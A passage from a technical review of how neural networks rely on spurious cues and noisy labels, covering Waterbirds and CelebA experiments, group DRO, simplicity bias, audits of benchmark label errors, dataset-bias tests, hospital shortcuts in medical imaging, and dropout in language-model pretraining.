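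A network could do badly on waterbirds on land because it relies on the background or because it has seen only 56 of them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) separated these explanations in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested them on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey.

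| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without a background to mislead them, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well. They had learned what waterbirds look like, but the background often influenced the second and third networks' predictions more than the bird did. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, which probably helped them recognise birds, though Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without such pretraining.

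### Why larger networks can rely more on the cue

An obvious remedy is to give rare groups more weight in the training loss. If every group in Waterbirds has the same total weight, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this remedy on models of different sizes.

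| Data | Model | Lowest worst-group error, small models | Worst-group error, models that fit every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet with 10 layers, varying width | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Logistic regression on up to 10,000 random features | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated | Logistic regression on random features | 28.5% | about 55% |

With extra weight on rare groups, larger models had lower average error, as in the second half of double descent, but higher worst-group error. Without that weight, worst-group error was high at every model size. In these experiments, increasing model size therefore cancelled the benefit of the extra weight but did not create the reliance on the misleading cue.

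Each of the simulation's 3,000 examples contains 100 numbers that reflect the true label and 100 that reflect the cue. Every number is +1 or −1 plus random noise, with a variance of 100 for the label numbers and 1 for the cue numbers. The cue agrees with the label in 90% of examples. Averaging the 100 label numbers reduces their noise to a standard deviation of 1, so the average has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples. Averaging the cue numbers recovers the cue almost perfectly.

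A model that relies on the cue must memorise the 300 examples where the cue is wrong, while one that relies on the label numbers must memorise about 476 (16% of 3,000). Each memorised example requires additional weight, and among the solutions that fit every label, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights. A large model therefore uses the cue and memorises the exceptions. A small model cannot memorise 300 heavily weighted exceptions, so it does better with the label numbers.

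This explanation requires the cue to agree with the label in a large majority of examples and to be less noisy than the true pattern. Sagawa and colleagues confirmed both conditions by varying them in the simulation. When the cue agreed with the label only half the time, the larger models had lower worst-group error than all the smaller ones. In that case, by the same count, a model relying on the cue would have had to memorise 1,500 examples.

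They also proved a version of the argument for a linear classifier with one true feature, one cue and a very large number of noise features that it can use to memorise. If $n$ is the number of training examples and $n_{\min}$ the number where the cue is wrong, the smallest weights that fit every label satisfy

$$\lVert w_{\text{cue}} \rVert^2 \le c_1 + c_2\, n_{\min}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{true}} \rVert^2 \ge c_3\, n$$

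where $w_{\text{cue}}$ ignores the true feature, $w_{\text{true}}$ ignores the cue, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are positive constants. When exceptions are rare enough, using the cue needs less weight. The worst-group error of the trained classifier is then at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. The theorem assumes at least 2,000 examples that follow the cue for every exception, whereas Waterbirds has about 19.

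The theory of logit growth explains why extra loss weight on rare groups stops working. For an example with a large margin, multiplying the loss by 62 has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 62$, or about 4.1. Once the network fits every label, all the margins keep growing, so this fixed difference becomes smaller relative to them. In the linear case, the model's weights converge to the same direction with or without the extra loss weight.

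Discarding examples from the common groups works better, because it changes how many examples a model has to memorise under each solution. Cutting every group in the simulation to 150 examples leaves 600. The cue is wrong for 300 of them, while the label numbers are misleading for only about 95. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with extra weight for rare groups, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

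Only the CelebA experiment provides evidence from trained neural networks, because the Waterbirds experiment kept the image features fixed and trained only a classifier on top of them. Sagawa and colleagues also cite studies in which larger models were more robust to some other changes in the data. The result is therefore specific to strong cues that few training examples contradict.

### Weight decay with and without a worst-group objective

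The 2019 study changed the training objective instead. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Sagawa and colleagues compared this objective with ordinary training on the average loss. They ran each with standard regularisation, a much stronger L2 penalty, or early stopping. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

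| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

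With ordinary training, the strong penalty made the network far worse on waterbirds on land, the rarest group. The penalty prevents the network from fitting every example, and misclassifying the rare ones reduces average accuracy the least. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land in the training data would lower average training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. The network's average test accuracy was still 95.7%.

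The penalty did make training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy within each group. On CelebA with ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 59 points lower on test data than on training data under standard regularisation, but less than 3 points lower under the strong penalty. This is why the strong penalty helps group DRO. The network can't satisfy the group DRO objective by memorising the rare examples, as it can under the standard penalty, so it has to find a pattern that also works for new examples from the rare group.

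The result did not hold for BERT, where a stronger L2 penalty left worst-group accuracy the same or lower, although early stopping helped. Strong regularisation was not always needed, since group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points with the standard settings.

A different regulariser produced a similar result. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) applied differentially private training to CelebA. Showing the network blond men more often had little effect on test accuracy for that group under ordinary training, but improved it under private training. They also prove that if changing one training example can barely alter the outcome of training, the network must behave similarly on training and test data.

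Weight decay can therefore make a changed training objective work, but it cannot identify the misleading cue. In these experiments, the researchers identified it when they defined the groups.

### The preference for simple features

Memorisation is only one reason why networks rely on cues. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argue that networks strongly prefer simple features, even when more complex ones predict the label just as well. They count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify with it. For example, colour might separate white swans from most bears with one straight cut, while shape needs a more complicated boundary but also works for polar bears.

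In the main image test, each picture had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always combined a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Replacing the photographs with random ones from either class did not change their accuracy, but doing the same with the digits reduced it to chance. One of these networks could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone, so they were not too hard for it to classify.

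The experiment also links spurious cues to over-confidence. The logits stayed almost the same when the photograph contradicted the digit, so the network was about as confident on a zero above a truck as on a zero above a car. On an ordinary test set, where digits and photographs always agree, the network would appear accurate and well calibrated.

Shah and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on simulated data with one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and many complex ones that were always right. The networks still relied only on the simple feature. Their test accuracy was about 95%, although the same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was removed. Training accuracy was above 98%, so the networks had apparently memorised most of the exceptions. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not solve the problem.

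Dropout made no noticeable difference either. Shah and colleagues tried rates of 5% and 10%, combined with two strengths of L2 penalty, on small networks and simulated data. In every case the network still depended entirely on the simple feature. These rates are far below the 50% that Hinton and colleagues originally used, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of stronger dropout. But there is reason to expect little benefit, because dropout encourages a network to spread information over many units, which it can do by storing many copies of the same simple feature.

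Kirichenko and colleagues found that the preference is less extreme when the training data contain exceptions. They used similar two-part pictures in which the digit was the cue and the lower half determined the label. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks got every example in the worst group wrong. When it matched 99% of the time, the networks learned the harder feature well. Even with a perfect match, a new classifier trained on the network's internal features could recover the harder feature if the lower half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well if it showed a car or a truck.

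In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (June 2026) use a proof to show how such a preference can arise during training. Each input consists of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The true label is $y = -x_1 x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ, and neither number alone predicts it. The third number, $x_3$, is the cue and equals the label in all but a small share $\lambda$ of examples.

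Early in training, only the cue $x_3$ correlates directly with the label. The network's first and second layers reinforce each other's use of it, and its weight grows exponentially. The examples that follow the cue soon have large margins, so their gradients become small. Because these examples make up almost all the data, the total gradient becomes too small for the network to learn the true rule. As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the cue and 0% on the exceptions, even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the true rule without the cue.

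The network in this proof trains on fresh examples at every step, so it cannot memorise them by repetition. A network can therefore learn to rely on a cue without overfitting a fixed training set, contrary to what the familiar argument about size suggests. The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the cue.

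### Batch normalisation and noisy images

Batch normalisation can make a network more fragile when image quality changes. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without batch normalisation on five standard datasets. It lowered robustness to random noise, and to small changes designed to mislead the network, by double-digit percentages.

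Part of this effect may arise because batch normalisation uses fixed averages after training instead of batch statistics. If noise doubles the variance of an activation, dividing by the standard deviation stored from training leaves the activation about 1.4 times as spread out as the values the next layer received in training. This failure differs from reliance on a spurious cue because the noise is not associated with any particular wrong label.

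### A false cue for using a tool

Language models that act as agents can learn false cues for which action to take, as well as for what to answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. They added a piece of irrelevant text to every factual question, where searching is useful. After training, they added the same text to mathematics problems and measured how much more often the model searched. The table gives the increase in percentage points on two sets of problems, the second of which was not used in training.

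| Text added to factual questions in training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| A label resembling an entry in a web index | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| An instruction on how to format the answer | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| The word "reference" in brackets | +7.7 | +20.1 |

The problem was not always visible in the final answers. With the web-index label, the share of GSM8K problems on which the model searched rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. With the formatting instruction, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

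When Yang and colleagues instead added programming text to the mathematics problems, the model did not learn to run unnecessary code on factual questions. They suggest that an agent learns a false cue for a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming text added to the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

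The strength of the correlation had a large effect. With the formatting instruction, unnecessary searches on DeepMath rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, but did not rise when 70% were. All these figures come from single training runs of 30 steps. The experiments also used only two tools, so the explanation based on competence is supported mainly by one comparison.

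Scoring the tool calls themselves as part of the reward almost eliminated the behaviour. A second language model classified each call as necessary or unnecessary for answering the question, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary call. As with group DRO, this remedy worked because someone had specified what the agent should not do.

### What the remedies need

A network often learns the true feature but gives it too little weight, so the remedy that takes the least computation is to retrain only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues freeze the rest of the network and fit a logistic regression to its internal features, using a small held-out set in which every group is equally common. This matched or outperformed more complicated methods on standard tests. Reusing the training examples for this step works less well, probably because the network has already memorised the exceptions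 among them.

Last-layer retraining needs data in which the cue no longer predicts the label, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) emphasises. The true feature must also reach the last layer, and Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes earlier. By retraining with features selected from all the layers, they significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several tests.

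Methods that use group labels throughout training can also do very well. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) penalises the last layer for using directions that separate groups within a class, and rewards it for using directions that separate classes within the same setting. The paper reports these accuracies on CelebA.

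| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 62.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 89.0% |
| Park and colleagues' method | 92.7% | 91.4% |

Both remedies lower average accuracy by a few points. The ordinary network's worst-group accuracy is 21 points higher here than in the 2019 study, so much of a new method's apparent gain can depend on how carefully researchers tuned the baseline.

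Instead of group labels, people can mark the irrelevant parts of each input, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. Training then penalises the network when changes in the marked region affect its output. The standard version of this loss is

$$L = \ell + \lambda\, \lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, the mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for the rest, and $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The last term is ordinary weight decay. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tested such methods on handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with the standard method and 94.7% with the best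 of their own.

Ghitu and colleagues then reduced the share of training images with masks and were surprised to find that the accuracy of most methods barely changed. Accuracy depended much more on the strength of weight decay, which they suspect may account for much of the robustness that earlier researchers credited to masks. The exception was their best method on this dataset, which used no weight decay and failed only when it had no masks at all. On a harder set of skin images with larger patches, masks mattered more.

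These results seem to conflict with Waterbirds, where weight decay alone made the problem worse. The size of the cue may explain the difference. An L2 penalty favours spreading weight over many inputs. In a linear model, raising a logit by 1 requires a sum of squared weights of at least 1/16 if the signal comes from 16 pixels of brightness 1, but only 1/100 if it comes from 100 such pixels. Weight decay would then discourage reliance on a small patch and encourage reliance on a background that fills most of the picture. Ghitu and colleagues also note that weight decay restrains useful features along with misleading ones, so it needs careful tuning even where it helps.

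Group labels may also be incomplete. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that any division of the data into groups includes at least one group such that, if group DRO omits it, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups or some optimal solution for them is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training. This does not imply that every omission does harm, but it shows that protecting the known groups does not guarantee protection for the others.

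Their own method needs no group labels for training. It weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the example's label, so examples with a low $p_i$ count more. It then learns a small correction to the logits. Without any group information, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. On MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2%.

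Wrong labels could undermine this approach. With $\gamma = 4$, an example whose label has a probability of 1% counts 43 times as much as one whose label has 95%. The first could be a correctly labelled waterbird on land or a landbird mislabelled "waterbird". Co-teaching and DivideMix instead discard such examples or replace their labels. If a dataset has both rare groups and label errors, telling them apart therefore requires more information, such as labels checked by a person.

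## Audits of real datasets for label errors and bias

Audits show how often existing datasets contain the kinds of errors and cues that can make networks fail when planted in experiments. Auditors usually study datasets and models without altering them, so they can rarely separate the effect of a network's size or regularisers from the effects of other differences between models.

### Label errors in ten test sets

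Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. To avoid inspecting every label by hand, they first used a method called confident learning to find suspicious ones. A model that has not trained on the example predicts a probability for each class. From these predictions, the method estimates how many labels are wrong in total. It then flags that many examples, starting with those where the following difference is lowest:

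$$p(\text{given label}) - \max_{k \,\neq\, \text{given label}} p(k)$$

Five crowd workers checked each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest datasets. Each worker chose the given label, the model's alternative, both or neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. On average, this confirmed 51% of the checked labels as errors.

| Dataset | Content | Estimated label errors |
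|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20 Newsgroups | forum posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs of objects | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
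| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.12% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%, but not every counted error is a plain mistake. A majority of workers preferred the model's alternative label for 1,428 of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, and thought that both labels applied for another 597.

The estimates are also too low, because the workers never saw the unflagged examples. When experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they counted 16% as errors, which brings ImageNet's total to nearly 20%. By their breakdown, both labels were right for about half of the images in that total.

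Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but it roughly reversed their ranking on the 1,428 images with a clear correction. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected test set if images with a clear correction made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

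The networks had not trained on these test images, so they could not have memorised the wrong labels. The larger networks had apparently learned regularities in the labelling mistakes. But Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate size as the cause, because developers may also have tuned newer networks to do well on the same flawed labels. The choice of images also explains part of the reversal, because no answer can match both the original and the corrected label, so a model that often matches one must often miss the other. Using a ResNet-50 to propose the corrections also favours networks that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second.

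### Errors in language-model benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models also contain errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions contain errors. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. These errors include unclear questions and questions with several right answers, as well as wrong answer keys.

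In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists. It estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The check relied partly on an AI system that searches the literature, so some of the disagreements may be the system's mistakes. Training data can have even more errors. In 2026 Zhu and Kang corrected 62% of a sample of training data from BIRD.

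Label errors in a test set distort a model's score, but only those in the training data can make it overfit.

### How human errors differ from random flips

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected labels from three paid crowd workers for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, lets researchers compare the workers' labels directly with the original ones. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote 9%. For 40.2% of the images, at least one of the three labels was wrong.

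Human errors cluster on particular images. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images but were all correct on only 59.79%, so they gave the same wrong label to about 0.48%, or roughly 240 images. If the workers had made errors independently at the same rates, spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would have happened on only three or four images. A majority vote therefore removes fewer human errors than it would if the errors were random.

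The errors also follow patterns within each class. Wei and colleagues divided the images of each class into five groups by their visual features. The mix of wrong labels differed between groups far more than it would by chance if errors depended only on the class ($p \approx 10^{-36}$). Song and colleagues cite a similar test on Clothing1M, which also found that the errors depend on the individual image. Confident learning, however, assumes that errors depend only on the class.

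Some apparent errors are reasonable answers to an ambiguous task. In the CIFAR-100 version of the dataset, workers often chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label is "flatfish".

Wei and colleagues measured the damage from label errors by training a ResNet-34 on the human labels and on synthetic labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. The last column gives the accuracy after training on the human labels with DivideMix.

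| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy, synthetic errors | Accuracy, human errors | DivideMix, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9.0% | 92.1% | 87.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 91.0% | 85.0% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever a worker gave one | 40.2% | 86.7% | 77.7% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 56.7% | 55.5% | 71.1% |

Human labelling errors did much more harm than synthetic ones on CIFAR-10, but only slightly more on CIFAR-100. The results for DivideMix show that human errors are not always hard to overcome, at least on small images with ten classes.

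Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorise human errors more easily. They counted an image as memorised when the network gave any class a probability above 95%, which measures confidence and does not distinguish memorisation from learning a pattern. *Generation and Analysis of Feature-Dependent Pseudo Noise for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proposes that errors tied to an image's features form an easy pattern, which a network can fit from the start of training along with the correct labels. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) also reports that such errors do more harm than errors that depend only on the class.

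Errors made by online sellers show the same effect on a much larger scale. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) contains 502,310 product titles from the Polish marketplace Allegro, in 5,692 categories. Sellers had put 15% of the products in the wrong category, and Allegro found these errors through customer complaints and staff checks. A text classifier trained on the correct categories was 74.9% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 72.0% when 15% of the training labels were randomly wrong, and to 63.7% when the training labels contained the sellers' errors.

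The classifier repeated up to 70% of the sellers' errors on products it had not seen in training. Rączkowska and colleagues call this memorisation, but a network can repeat an error on a new product only if the error follows a pattern. For example, sellers often listed all-season tyres as summer tyres and safety shoes as ordinary ankle boots. Repeating 70% of the errors would affect about 10% of all products, close to the 11-point loss in accuracy.

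None of the nine special training methods in the study improved accuracy by more than 0.02 points, and methods that discarded suspicious examples often reduced it. The classifiers used neither weight decay nor dropout, so the study does not show whether these would have helped. The study may also overstate the difference between real and random errors, because the correctly listed products were popular items and the mislabelled ones may have been harder to classify for other reasons.

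### A contrary result from web searches

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) found in *Beyond Synthetic Noise* that real label errors can do less harm than random ones. They searched the web for the names of 100 object classes and 196 car models, and had people check whether each image matched its label. They then replaced 0% to 80% of the images in two clean datasets with mislabelled web images. For comparison, they gave random wrong labels to the same shares of the original images.

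The table shows the highest validation accuracy reached during training, averaged over ten noise levels, for networks trained from scratch. "Standard" training already included some weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. For the last column, the researchers searched for the best dropout rate.

| Dataset | Errors | Standard training | Tuned dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet (objects) | random | 58.3% | 59.3% |
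| Mini-ImageNet (objects) | web | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| Stanford Cars | random | 53.8% | 62.8% |
| Stanford Cars | web | 77.7% | 84.1% |

With web errors, accuracy also fell much less between its peak and the end of training, so early stopping had less benefit. When the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, web errors were still less harmful on the car images, but the two kinds of error were about equally harmful on the object images.

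Real label errors have different sources and effects, which may explain the conflict with CIFAR-10N and AlleNoise. A worker who labels a truck "automobile" blurs the boundary between two classes that the network must tell apart. An image search for a class often returns objects that belong to none of the classes. Learning to label such an object "truck" does little harm to test accuracy, because the test set contains no such objects.

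Jiang and colleagues provide rare evidence on regularisers under real label errors. Tuned dropout helped considerably on the car images and slightly on the object images. Networks with tuned weight decay failed to train from scratch, and when they started from ImageNet weights, weight decay changed accuracy by about 2 points or less. These results are averages that include training sets without added errors, so they do not show how much of dropout's gain came from resisting wrong labels.

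### Calibration and the search for mislabelled examples

Poor calibration can make label errors harder to find. Many detection methods flag a label as a possible error if the model gives it a low probability. A model trained on few examples of a class is often under-confident about that class, so these methods tend to flag correct labels in that class too.

Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, calibrated the model's probabilities on held-out data before looking for label errors. They tested four detection methods on 19 text and numeric datasets, where simple labelling rules had produced between 3% and 50% wrong labels. They then removed the least trusted examples and trained a new classifier on the rest. Calibration significantly lowered the new classifier's test loss for all four methods. It also stopped the methods from removing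 a disproportionate share of examples from small classes.

About 100 held-out examples were enough for a reliable benefit, but only if their labels were correct. When the held-out labels were as noisy as the training labels, results were about as likely to get worse as to get better. Chibane and colleagues used only linear classifiers, so the finding may not carry over to deep networks.

They suggest temperature scaling for such networks, but with two classes and a single model it would not change the order of the examples, so the method would flag the same ones. The study's calibration methods can also shift probabilities towards one class.

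Removing examples that look mislabelled can also make dataset bias worse. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested scores that rate how difficult each training example is. One score was the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, and a large distance is also a natural sign of a wrong label. On all five datasets in their main comparison, including Waterbirds, this score was much better than chance at identifying examples that contradict a spurious cue. Deleting the most difficult examples would therefore remove many of those that could teach a network not to rely on the cue.

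### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested for dataset bias by training a classifier to name the dataset an image came from. This should be almost impossible if the datasets were fair samples of the same visual world. With 1,000 training images from each of 12 datasets, a linear classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When they used only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The car pictures still differed between datasets. For example, one dataset mostly showed cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

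They also tested how well classifiers trained on one dataset could find images containing cars in another. Average precision (a score that rewards ranking the right images first) was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. These classifiers used hand-designed image features rather than deep networks, so this kind of failure can occur without large networks.

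*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with three much larger collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A network with 27 million parameters, trained on a million images from each, identified the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time, and 20 machine learning researchers who could browse the training images averaged 45.4%.

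Liu and He drew three artificial "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise up to 10,000 training images from each but did no better than guessing on new ones, so the network was not relying on memorisation in the real task. A network with only 7,000 parameters, far fewer than the three million training images, still reached 72.4% accuracy on that task. Datasets can therefore contain cues that even a very small network can learn.

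Researchers still disagree about what these cues are. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the images and trained new classifiers on what was left. Training on the original images gave 82.0% accuracy in their shorter runs.

| Information kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| One-sentence description written by a model | 63.8% |
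| Paragraph-long description written by a model | 66.1% |
| Map of the type of object at each point | 69.8% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |

The descriptions contain no pixels, so the results based on them are good evidence that the datasets differ in content. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute most of the accuracy to image size instead. The three collections have different typical resolutions, and resizing an image to a standard size leaves traces of its original size. When they gave trained networks meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. They then grouped real images by content, without using the dataset names. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of images.

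That last figure probably understates the differences in content. Sorting images into three groups separates them by their most prominent differences, perhaps into people, products and landscapes. Two datasets could contain these in very different proportions without the groups matching the datasets. Most plausibly, content alone identifies the source about two thirds of the time, and traces of image processing account for much of the rest.

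If a classifier can tell which dataset an image came from, that dataset's images carry a recognisable signature. A classifier trained for another purpose may not use that signature, or may use it without harm. The signature can become a spurious cue only if it also predicts the label.

### Hospitals as spurious cues

Medical images also often contain traces of where they came from. Wachinger and colleagues could identify the dataset a brain scan came from with 71.5% accuracy, according to Saleknia and Sabokrou. Traces that identify a hospital become dangerous if one hospital has many more patients with the disease than another.

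In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where only 1.2% did. A network could correctly identify an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time.

The measure of performance was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On the combined data, ranking images only by their source gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources to detect pneumonia reached 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

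That drop alone does not prove the network used the hospital as a cue, because the Indiana patients and equipment may have differed in other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore created training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When it was equally common at both, performance held up in Indiana. When it was ten times as common at one site, performance improved on new images from the training sites but not on images from Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary audit provides. It identifies the link between hospital and disease as the cause of the gap, but does not show whether a smaller network or stronger regularisation would have reduced it.

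DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays relied partly on details outside the lungs, such as text markers near the edge of the image. Researchers had often taken X-rays with and without COVID-19 from different collections, so networks could separate them by their source. The networks were accurate on images from the same collections but did much worse on images from new hospitals.

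In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models, trained on X-rays together with written reports, on five datasets from around the world. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, especially in patients who belonged to several of these groups, such as Black women. The models' internal features also contained substantial information about patients' demographic characteristics, but this does not prove that the information caused the missed diagnoses.

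## Language models trained on repeated text, and their confidence after post-training

Developers build large language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Each token serves as the label for the text before it, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using far less data and often a different objective. Overfitting becomes a serious problem when developers repeat the pretraining text many times, while over-confidence mostly appears after post-training.

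### One pass over the text

In a single pass over the training data, every batch contains text the model has not seen. The loss on that batch, measured before the update, therefore estimates the loss on new text from the same source. Each gradient step lowers the test loss on average, and training loss cannot fall far below test loss. It does fall far below when a network sees the same 50,000 images 200 times.

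Most language models also have fewer parameters than training labels. A common rule for compute-efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, and some developers use about 2,000. By contrast, the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had 33 parameters per image.

Dropout therefore has little overfitting to prevent. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) measured how much dropout harms performance. They pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. They compared training without dropout to training with dropout rates of 10% or 30%, and also tried "early dropout", which they switched off after the first 35% of training.

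The models without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. The Pythia models without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After fine-tuning, BERT without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was worse than none, and higher rates hurt performance more. Liu and colleagues used dropout during fine-tuning, where the model saw the same examples more than once. Their largest model was small by current standards, but developers of large models had already mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining.

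### Repeated text

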